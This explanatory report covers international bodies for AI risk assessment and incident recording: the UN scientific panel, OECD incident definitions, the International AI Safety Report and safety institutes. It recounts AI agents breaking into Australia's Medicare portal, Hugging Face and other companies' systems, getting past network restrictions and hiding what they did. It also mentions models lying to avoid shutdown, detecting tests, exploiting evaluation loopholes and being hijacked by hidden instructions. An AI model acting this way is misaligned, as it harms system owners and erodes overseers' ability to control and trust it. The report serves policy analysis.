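# International Scientific Bodies for Assessing AI Risks and Recording AI Incidents

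## What would an international body for AI risk do, and where did the idea come from?

An international scientific body for artificial intelligence (AI) would assess how dangerous AI systems are and record what goes wrong with them, for governments that mostly cannot do either alone. The best-known proposals for one, from 2023, took as their model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has summarised climate science for governments since the United Nations (UN) established it in 1988. Parts of the idea now exist. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, collects accounts of AI failures from the world's press. Other parts have not been built, and nobody has connected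 the existing ones.

One reason to work across borders is that an AI system can cause harm in one country while a company in another holds the evidence. In 2026 an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with little or no step-by-step human instruction) from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and did so by emailing an inbox for the general public. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The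 Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report such a break-in, so the companies could largely choose when to disclose it. OpenAI could study its own agent and the Australian government knew what the portal held, but a third country whose systems the same agent might try next had neither kind of evidence. In the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé call this kind of situation an evidence dilemma, in which officials either act on thin information or wait for conclusive data that may arrive too late. They add that a model's behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict what it does after release. Better testing alone would therefore not give officials the evidence they need.

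By September 2026, speakers at a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council were calling for an international response. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged governments to set up fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and common standards for measuring models' capabilities and assessing risk.

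### Four functions

Requests like these run several jobs together, and four of them are worth keeping apart.

In a scientific assessment of risk, independent experts give a structured judgement of what the evidence shows, how sure they are and where they disagree. An assessment usually covers a class of systems or dangers. An assessor considering the Medicare breach would ask how often agents escape the environments in which companies test them, and whether newer models do so more often.

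Recording incidents means collecting reports of individual events in one format, so that officials in other countries can find, compare and count them. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) drew up such a format for the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They started with 88 candidate fields from four existing schemes and kept 29. Seven are mandatory, including the severity of the event, the type of harm and the AI system's part in it. The framework doesn't oblige anyone to act on a report, or offer guidance on what a developer or government should do after an incident. It leaves the response to each country.

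An obligation to act needs an intervention threshold, which is a level of risk, capability or harm, set in advance, at which an agreed action becomes mandatory. A hypothetical rule might require a developer to suspend any agent that enters a government system without permission, and to restart it only after an outside evaluator has examined the cause. Someone must have the authority to enforce such a rule, and neither a scientific panel nor a database operator has it by default.

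The remaining job is to reach countries through regional, national and local offices that pass reports up and alerts down. If Australia had had a national contact point for AI, a single office with a known address and someone on duty, OpenAI would have had little reason to write to a public inbox, though it might still have waited a month.

These functions can interfere with each other, which is the main reason to separate them. The OECD's 2023 *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* includes notes from workshops where participants worried that mandatory reporting could discourage companies from volunteering information, especially about near misses. A company that expects to be penalized for what it reports has a reason to report less. The drawback of separation is that a body that only assesses and records can track a growing danger without anyone having to respond.

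### What counts as an incident

All of this works across borders only if countries define an incident in roughly the same way. Bengio asked for a common definition in 2026, but Perset and Aranda (2024) had already proposed one for the OECD in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, experts deliberated on the definition for over 18 months.

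The definitions divide harm that has happened from harm that could. Four kinds of harm count:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms. An AI hazard could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. The examples below illustrate these terms with a self-driving car. The first three are based on an example in the OECD's 2023 stocktaking, and the fourth applies the 2024 definition.

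| Term | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | The system could plausibly cause one of the four harms | A company sells self-driving cars with a known defect |
| Near miss (a type of hazard) | The system almost caused harm, and luck prevented it | A car fails to stop at a junction and hits nothing |
| AI incident | One of the four harms has happened | The car hits a cyclist, who escapes with bruises |
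| Serious AI incident | Someone has died, or the harm to health, rights, property, communities or the environment is serious, or the disruption of infrastructure is serious and irreversible | The car kills the cyclist |

Definitions of a near miss differ slightly. The 2023 text reserves the term for cases where circumstances, rather than a safety measure, prevented the harm. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, meaning events that could have led to an incident. The difference matters for agents. If an alarm stops an agent halfway out of its test environment, a safeguard has worked, so the event is not a near miss under the 2023 text, but it still fits the 2024 definition of a hazard. The broader definition seems better for learning from such events, because the weakness that let the agent get halfway is the same whatever stopped it.

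The threshold for a serious incident has also changed. In the 2023 working version, any bodily injury could make an incident serious, so the bruised cyclist's case would have qualified. The 2024 version requires death or serious harm to health. More importantly, Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means, so two countries can adopt the same definition and still classify the same event differently. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* includes the cases of a woman who lost 830,000 euros to fraudsters who used AI-generated images and videos to pose as the actor Brad Pitt, and a man who spent ten days in jail after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a handbag thief. The first is plainly an incident, because financial loss counts as harm to property, and the second is one if wrongful imprisonment is treated as a violation of rights, but whether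 either is serious depends on the jurisdiction.

Neither case has much in common with the escaped agents that drove the politics of 2026. The OECD's definitions cover deliberate misuse, as in the fraud, and even harm that occurs before release, such as a developer infringing copyright while training a model. The most serious incidents they cover are "AI disasters", which disrupt a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. An international record that used these definitions would contain a lot of ordinary fraud and error, along with the rare event that might call for joint action.

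### The proposals of 2023

In July 2023, before there was an agreed vocabulary, six researchers proposed a Global AI Observatory. They were professors Geoff Mulgan (University College London) and Thomas Malone (Massachusetts Institute of Technology), Lewis Hammond (Cooperative AI Foundation), Joshua Tan (Metagovernance Project), and Saffron Huang and Divya Siddharth (both Collective Intelligence Project). *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) lists six areas of activity, starting with a global, standardised incident database. Each entry would describe the AI system's purpose, its uses, and how its makers had trained and evaluated it. The researchers gave the example of biological risk, where AI could help someone create a dangerous pathogen and a structured account of such events could help others guard against them. They also hoped that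 standard reports would reduce the chance of miscommunication between states in an arms race over AI.

The observatory would also keep a registry of the AI systems with the largest effects, judged by the number of people affected, the hours they spend with the system and what is at stake for them. It would pool data on spending and uses, run working groups on fields such as jobs and health care, offer model laws for governments to adapt, and publish an annual report looking two to three years ahead. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter version by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, kept four of the six areas and left out the pooled data and the model laws. The model laws were the activity closest to telling governments what to do, so omitting them fits the authors' view that governments should make those decisions. The observatory would have assessed risk and recorded incidents,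 but the proposal did not include intervention thresholds or a network of offices.

A day before the longer version appeared, the same publisher, the nonprofit Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, released a wider plan developed with the engineers' association IEEE. *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023) also centred on an observatory, with four registries: adverse incidents, new and expected applications, the history of AI systems, and the origin of data, code and models. Reports would come as close to real time as possible, so that governments could coordinate a response before significant harm occurred. A separate body would have "limited enforcement powers" to promote compliance with global standards. The plan came closer than the others from 2023 to settling who acts, but it named no level of harm or capability at which anyone must act. It suggested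 housing the observatory in an existing neutral organisation that could work with other technical bodies, but it did not describe regional or local offices. It acknowledged that it had not worked out how to keep the system neutral or who would settle disagreements.

The comparison with the climate panel reached a larger audience that October, shortly before the first international AI safety summit, in Britain. In a *Financial Times* article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman (2023) and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued that politicians needed to understand AI before they regulated it. The IPCC appealed to them because it does no fundamental research of its own and instead gathers what science has established. They thought an AI panel that did no primary research and made no policy proposals could avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a more active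 role. It would monitor the field, give early warning and be a trusted body for companies to report to.

Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from the Carnegie Council, published a fuller outline by seven authors, including Suleyman, Schmidt, the Endowment's then president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a panel of experts from around the world with stable funding and a remit limited to safety and security. The panel would regularly evaluate what AI can do, where the technology is heading and what risks follow. At first it would only find facts. It should avoid acquiring regulatory or policymaking authority, and should protect companies' intellectual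 property so that they would feel comfortable sharing detailed information. The outline covers only one of the four functions, risk assessment, and includes no incident database, thresholds or offices.

A reasonable argument for starting so small is that states that disagree about regulation may still agree to share facts. Mulgan and colleagues called shared knowledge a necessary condition for more serious regulation later. The plans are weakest on access to companies' information. Suleyman and Schmidt expected a trusted panel to create norms of openness even before any law required it, and to rely on public information where companies held back. Mulgan and colleagues added rewards for whistleblowers and rules on access to models, but did not say who could enforce the rules. None of the four plans explains what happens when a company prefers to finish its own inquiry first, as OpenAI did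 in the Medicare case. Amodei also had a potential conflict of interest, because he ran a company whose products the panel would have assessed.

Mulgan and colleagues warned that the greatest risk was multiple unconnected efforts, and this is largely what happened. Scientific assessment advanced furthest, through the International AI Safety Report and then the UN Panel. Incident recording made partial progress. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor's database draws on news articles and probably holds only a subset of the world's incidents. In 2025 the OECD was still developing a channel for outside submissions.

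The functions that the 2023 plans mostly left out returned to the agenda after the agent incidents of 2026. On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states is a modest response, but none of the 2023 plans had tied any action to a capability threshold. The original signatories did not include the United States or China, where the developers of the most capable models are based.

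On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister Lawrence Wong, one of the signatories, suggested a smaller and more concrete step, in which willing countries would try out incident reporting together (CNA, *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that the pilot would cover near misses and collect reports from governments and businesses that use AI, since developers may never hear of the failures these users encounter. Finland and Norway promised expert talks but gave no timetable, and they did not say in their statement that anyone had accepted the pilot.

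| Function | Does anyone perform it internationally in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Yes. The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report both do. |
| Recording incidents | In part. The OECD collects incidents from the news, but no worldwide body receives reports directly from developers and governments as a matter of duty. |
| Setting intervention thresholds | No. The September 2026 call asks UN members to explore an institution that would convene states at such points. |
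| Reaching countries through regional and local offices | No. No international body runs a network of national contact points for AI incidents. |

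## Which international bodies assess AI risks today, and how do they work?

Risk assessment is the only one of the four functions that already has international bodies devoted to it. The UN Panel reviews research on AI for every UN member state. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit in Britain, reviews research on the most capable systems. Both rely on other people's evidence. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, produces some of its own evidence through joint experiments.

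### The UN Panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly created the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Member states asked the Panel to bring together and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, but gave it no laboratory and no right to demand information from a company or a government.

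The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. According to the UN Panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The UN secretary-general recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they chose Yoshua Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines.

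The General Assembly confined the Panel to the non-military domain, so the Panel's first report left out autonomous weapons and any malicious use of chemical and biological technologies that touches on military matters. It would be hard to say whether the Panel could consider an AI agent that escaped from a defence ministry's test environment, since the damage might be entirely civilian.

The Panel's reports must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members can report that a safeguard fails and describe how airlines or hospitals handle similar failures, but they are not supposed to tell governments which rule to adopt. They don't always keep to this. In the July 2026 report they wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is close to a recommendation, though it doesn't specify what the law should require.

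The Panel must produce one summary report each year and can add shorter thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. Its co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear members' views. They gave one such briefing on 19 June 2026 (United Nations, 2026), less than two weeks before the first report came out.

The annual report then goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next will be in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue cannot regulate anything either. Its co-chairs write a summary, and the 2027 co-chairs must also hold talks among governments to seek "common understandings" on priorities. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement in which governments promised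 to create the Panel. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel continues. Governments can therefore be discussing a finding within about a year, but none has to respond to it.

### The July 2026 report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The central warning of the *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. The Panel plans a comprehensive report for 2027.

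Part of the evidence is a set of test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that researchers wrote to be hard for AI models, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Scores like these show that capabilities are growing, but the Panel gives several reasons why they are a poor guide to danger:

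- A model may have memorised the answers during training.
- Many tests have become so easy that they no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one.
- Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and could hide what they can do.
- Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share.

The Panel considers AI agents a break from earlier systems because officials designed oversight for software whose output a person checks. Agents are also easy to hijack. In one study, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that widely used coding agents read, and the agents ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

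The Panel also reported on who controls AI and who benefits from it. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. In health care and education, the Panel found that good results depended on the conditions in which AI was used. AI screening for a diabetic eye disease reached more than 600,000 people in India and saved thousands from preventable blindness, but it relied on an existing care network to treat patients. In a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot raised scores in mathematics practice by 48%, but students who had relied on it did worse in a later assessment. A version that gave students hints and guided them through the steps raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the harm to later performance.

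Language is another source of unequal risk. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", an error that a safety test in English would not find.

The UN Panel expresses its confidence less clearly than the IPCC, which attaches graded terms to its findings, so that "likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 66%. The Panel has no such scale. It states that its report reflects a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point, so readers know that someone disagreed but not about what. In the body of the report, for example, the Panel writes that people increasingly observe AI deception in practice, citing models that lied and cheated to avoid shutdown. In the executive summary, it places such resistance to shutdown in laboratory settings. A minister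 would find one version more worrying than the other, and a graded scale would have pushed the members to settle on one.

The Panel covers economics better, because it sets conflicting results side by side. Relative employment has fallen by roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel suggests that national institutions may explain the difference. It also lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs, the size of the risk that AI will help someone cause a pandemic, and whether governance works. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary company commitments, but found little evidence about what they achieve.

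The report makes little use of incident evidence. The Panel treats incident reporting as one way to track how a system behaves after release. It mentions the reporting duty that the European Union is introducing for providers of high-risk systems, as well as the incident databases of the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it compares the growth of such databases with established practice in other high-risk industries. It wants reporting rules to establish who was in operational control when an agent caused harm. The Panel takes no rates or trends from the databases and instead cites individual cases, such as a mother's testimony to the US Congress about a chatbot's part in her 14-year-old son's suicide.

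A case like that can show that a harm is possible, but not whether it is becoming more common, which a yearly assessment ought to track. The Panel acknowledges part of this problem, writing that existing evidence on how AI affects people and societies captures "snapshots" and misses how events accumulate over time.

### From a study to a published sentence

The report's executive summary includes a finding that began as an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR wanted a measure of progress that would stay useful as tests became too easy. Its researchers timed skilled people on a range of software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. They estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizons grew exponentially with release date, and in March 2025 METR estimated that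 they were doubling about every seven months.

If the horizon today is *h* and doubles every *d* months, it will be *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months, so a small change in *d* makes a large difference over time. The research group Epoch AI later plotted METR's measurements beside its own index of capabilities and found that the doubling time, previously 6.6 months, has been 4.6 months since October 2024. The UN Panel adapted that chart for its report and cited METR's study as evidence that capabilities are accelerating.

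The Panel's executive summary cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that the best AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. The Panel added that, at this rate, agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

The sentence is accurate, and the word "certain" preserves an important limit, since METR's tasks don't represent all software work, let alone all work. But the summary doesn't explain that "can accomplish" means succeeding half the time. It also makes "four to seven months" look like a margin of error, when the chart suggests that the range mostly reflects a speed-up. The forecast starts from four hours, the top of the chart's scale. A 40-hour working week is 3.3 doublings away, or about 15 months at the faster rate and 22 at the slower. The forecast has held up reasonably well so far, as by December 2026 agents often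 finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### The September 2026 brief on AI agents

A yearly report is too slow for an emergency, but the Panel can publish thematic briefs more quickly. Its first brief analyses how AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between May and July 2026. The Panel published the brief on 21 September, less than three months after the activity ended, as world leaders were gathering in New York. It released an "advance unedited version" and will post updated versions at the same address, keeping the earlier ones available.

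According to the UN Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the page that accompanies the brief, the Panel worked from public material: disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. This was enough to explain how the incident fitted a known pattern. The Panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer, restrain or shut down an autonomous AI system. In the UN Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

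The Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it did not treat that uncertainty as reassuring. Its main inference was that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It also pointed out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which is the basic argument for a shared record. It made no recommendations, but described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage comparable risks.

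The press release gives two explanations of the incident. The "immediate lesson" is that someone neglected basic cybersecurity. The "more insidious and grave concern" is that today's training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. The Panel mainly emphasized the second explanation, and critics objected.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives an agent a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules. They also question why the Panel chose this case, and why it put so much emphasis on contested scenarios when ordinary corporate liability already gives governments grounds to act.

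Tucker and colleagues also think the Panel read too much into text the agents wrote. The Panel had warned that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were only shorthand for observable behaviour. Yet elsewhere in the brief it wrote that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to benefit the group. In their view, the agents' text reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context, and should not count as evidence of intention.

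The criticism is strongest on motive. The Panel itself had written in July that a model's stated reasoning is useful for oversight only if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, and nobody can yet guarantee that. But most of the Panel's case rests on actions, such as getting past a network restriction, which can be established without treating an agent's notes as its thoughts. The two sides also disagree less about blame than they seem to. The Panel attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", and it discussed liability, including the difficulty of proving causation and of covering losses too large for one firm. A successful lawsuit would also do little to help another government find out whether its own systems were exposed.

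A simpler explanation for the Panel's choice of this case is that two companies had published accounts of it and METR had investigated it, so the Panel had material to review. Relying on public material is also a weakness, because a panel that does so will tend to study incidents that companies have documented, which may not be the most serious ones.

*UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story carried by Global Issues, described the Panel's concern imprecisely. It explained misalignment as agents acting "in a similar way to a threat", whereas the Panel's brief was about agents pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions.

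### The International AI Safety Report

The UN Panel had earlier work to draw on. At the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, in England, governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI, and Bengio led the work. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. The second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026.

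More than 100 experts contributed. A team of more than 30 wrote the drafts, and outside specialists reviewed the early ones. A consolidated draft then went to an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers considered the comments but had full discretion over the text. Like the UN Panel, they make no specific policy recommendations. The published list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States.

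The 2026 edition has a narrower scope than the UN Panel, covering only general-purpose AI and "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. Partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel's work, it omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition included. It sorts the remaining risks into three groups: malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks; malfunctions, including loss of control; and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy.

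One of their most important findings is that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A collection of incident reports would not show either finding, because both concern what testers failed to establish.

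The writers draw on forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, and judge it plausible that by 2030 progress could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This is honest about the uncertainty, but it leaves governments to decide which of three very different futures to prepare for.

A yearly cycle is slow for this subject, so the team also published two shorter updates between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, in November 2025, covered technical safeguards and risk management. Even so, the main report became outdated quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, while the UN Panel's chart has a scale of up to four hours. Part of this gap probably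 arises because "reliably" implies a stricter standard than METR's, which is success half the time. But agents also improved a great deal during the year, so an official who relied on the February figure in December would have badly underestimated them.

Agreement between the Safety Report and the UN Panel is weaker confirmation than it seems. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Two more members of the UN Panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN Panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including for the claim that assurances of safety depend largely on developers' goodwill. The overlap saves time and keeps terms consistent, but an error in the Safety Report could easily pass into the UN Panel's later work.

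### The network of AI safety institutes

The safety institutes, unlike either group of reviewers, can run a model to settle a doubtful point. Their international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes its work better, since the members mostly compare and improve testing methods.

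Singapore's institute led one joint exercise with partners from eight other members to test whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. The testers chose two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. They translated a common set of requests into ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi, Telugu, Malay, English and French, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. The requests covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. Another AI model and human speakers of the languages both graded the answers.

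The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated grader, compared with human graders, both varied with the language and the type of harm. The result about graders may be more useful. Testers increasingly use AI models to grade answers because people are slow and expensive, and a grader that misjudges answers in one language can make a weak safeguard look strong. The testers also concluded that translations need to fit the local culture and that human graders need clearer instructions. To show why local detail matters, the UN Panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa, which might involve mobile payments and a local language, and which a translated American prompt could miss.

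Using open-weight models made the exercise possible, because every institute could run the same system without a company's permission. But the results did not cover the most capable models, which companies keep on their own servers. A later joint exercise tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Those results are harder to compare, because an agent's behaviour depends on its tools and surroundings as well as the model.

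Individual institutes sometimes negotiate access to AI models before release. In 2024, the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way, by agreement with the company. The rest of the network does not automatically get the same access.

The UN Panel mentions the network only once, in a list of forums that it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It describes a UN platform for continuous dialogue among developers, governments and scientists as a promising addition. The platform would include many more countries, but dialogue alone would not give them access to models for testing.

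### How the three compare

| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report | Network of AI safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A General Assembly resolution; opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI | The 2023 Bletchley summit; emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Cooperation between member governments; methods for testing advanced AI |
| Speed | One report a year, plus briefs; the first brief took less than three months | Editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two updates in between | Occasional joint exercises |
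| Access to unreleased models | No right of access | No right of access; companies comment on drafts | None in the language test, which used open-weight models; some institutes have access by agreement with companies |
| Original testing | No, it reviews evidence | No, it reviews evidence | Yes |

The UN Panel, which has the widest membership, therefore has some of the weakest access. Suppose a national institute tests an unreleased model and finds that it can escape from its test environment. The institute's own government can learn of this at once. The other 190 or so UN members will learn of it through the Panel only if the institute or the company publishes the result, perhaps months later. The Safety Report has a slightly closer link to the testers, since staff of the UK's AI Security Institute serve in its secretariat, but it also relies on published research. Countries without their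 own institute therefore have to wait for others to publish such findings.

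## Can such a body be independent of governments and companies?

Countries that cannot test advanced AI models themselves have to trust the UN Panel's findings, so they have good reason to ask whether a government or company influenced those findings. Outsiders cannot measure neutrality directly, but they can check who nominates and appoints the members, what interests members must declare, who funds the work, who approves the text, and who controls the data. The UN Panel has the most independence over its text and the least over data, most of which belong to the companies it assesses.

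### Who chooses the members

Anyone could apply to join the Panel during an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The UN General Assembly's resolution required the secretary-general to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, but he drew up the list of 40 himself. The Assembly then voted on it.

The United States asked for that vote to be recorded, which several governments said they regretted. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia supported the list, as did Russia and China.

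The United States objected to the Panel as a whole, not to particular members. Its representative called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Two Americans sit on the Panel despite this objection.

Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, saying the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a large state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine could not vote against that expert alone, so it abstained on the whole list.

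This procedure makes it hard for any one government to place or block a member, but it gives the secretary-general and his staff a lot of discretion. Many different lists of members could have met the published criteria (expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and genders).

### Interests and money

Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so during their term. Members also have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", under which each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

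Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, found no declarations of individual members' interests in the Panel's July report. Without these declarations, outsiders cannot judge Ukraine's complaint or any other. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish full declarations and set up a similar committee, with rules on when a member must step aside.

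Members' ties to industry are an obvious concern. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke counts four Panel members whose main job is at a large US technology company. Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Under the European Union's (2025) rules for its own scientific panel on AI, experts should be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, so employees of such a company would not qualify.

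The European test is more clear-cut, but it excludes people who have seen how companies build and test their models. Four members out of 40 cannot decide a report's conclusions by themselves. Requiring members to publish their interests and step aside when they have a conflict would probably deal with most of the problem while losing less expertise.

The Panel also depends on donations. The General Assembly asked for secretariat support from existing UN resources and encouraged states, companies, foundations and others to contribute, on condition that their contributions are public. AI companies may therefore help fund the Panel, but its July report lists none among its donors, which are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that originated in technology wealth. The secretariat wrote that the Panel could not have done its work without these donors, but did not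 state the amounts or conditions of their donations.

Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture. They would prefer pooled contributions, so that nobody could link one government's money to a particular output. (Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclosed beneath the article that it had received Omidyar money too.) Pooling would reduce donors' influence but wouldn't guarantee enough money. The IPCC has a common trust fund, but in July 2025 its secretariat still had to write to member countries for more money. The IPCC has also cut staff travel and frozen a vacant post.

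### Who approves the text

Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could filter the UN Panel's reports. According to the Panel's FAQ, they can't do so through the UN, because the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The three United Nations University staff who helped edit and draft the July report answered to the Panel on substance and to the university only on administration.

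Governments and UN officials do have less direct ways to influence the Panel. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy agenda, coordinates the secretariat and raises its funds. Oweke writes that member states had been unwilling to give the office this job and had wanted to involve more UN agencies, partly because the agencies compete for mandates and donations. Panel members who want the Panel to survive the General Assembly's 2027 review also have a reason not to offend too many governments.

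It is also unclear how the members settle disagreements among themselves. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to both write and apply the procedures. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the result. Tucker and colleagues were still asking for this in July, including a definition of the "broad consensus" claimed in the report.

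### How governments approve climate reports

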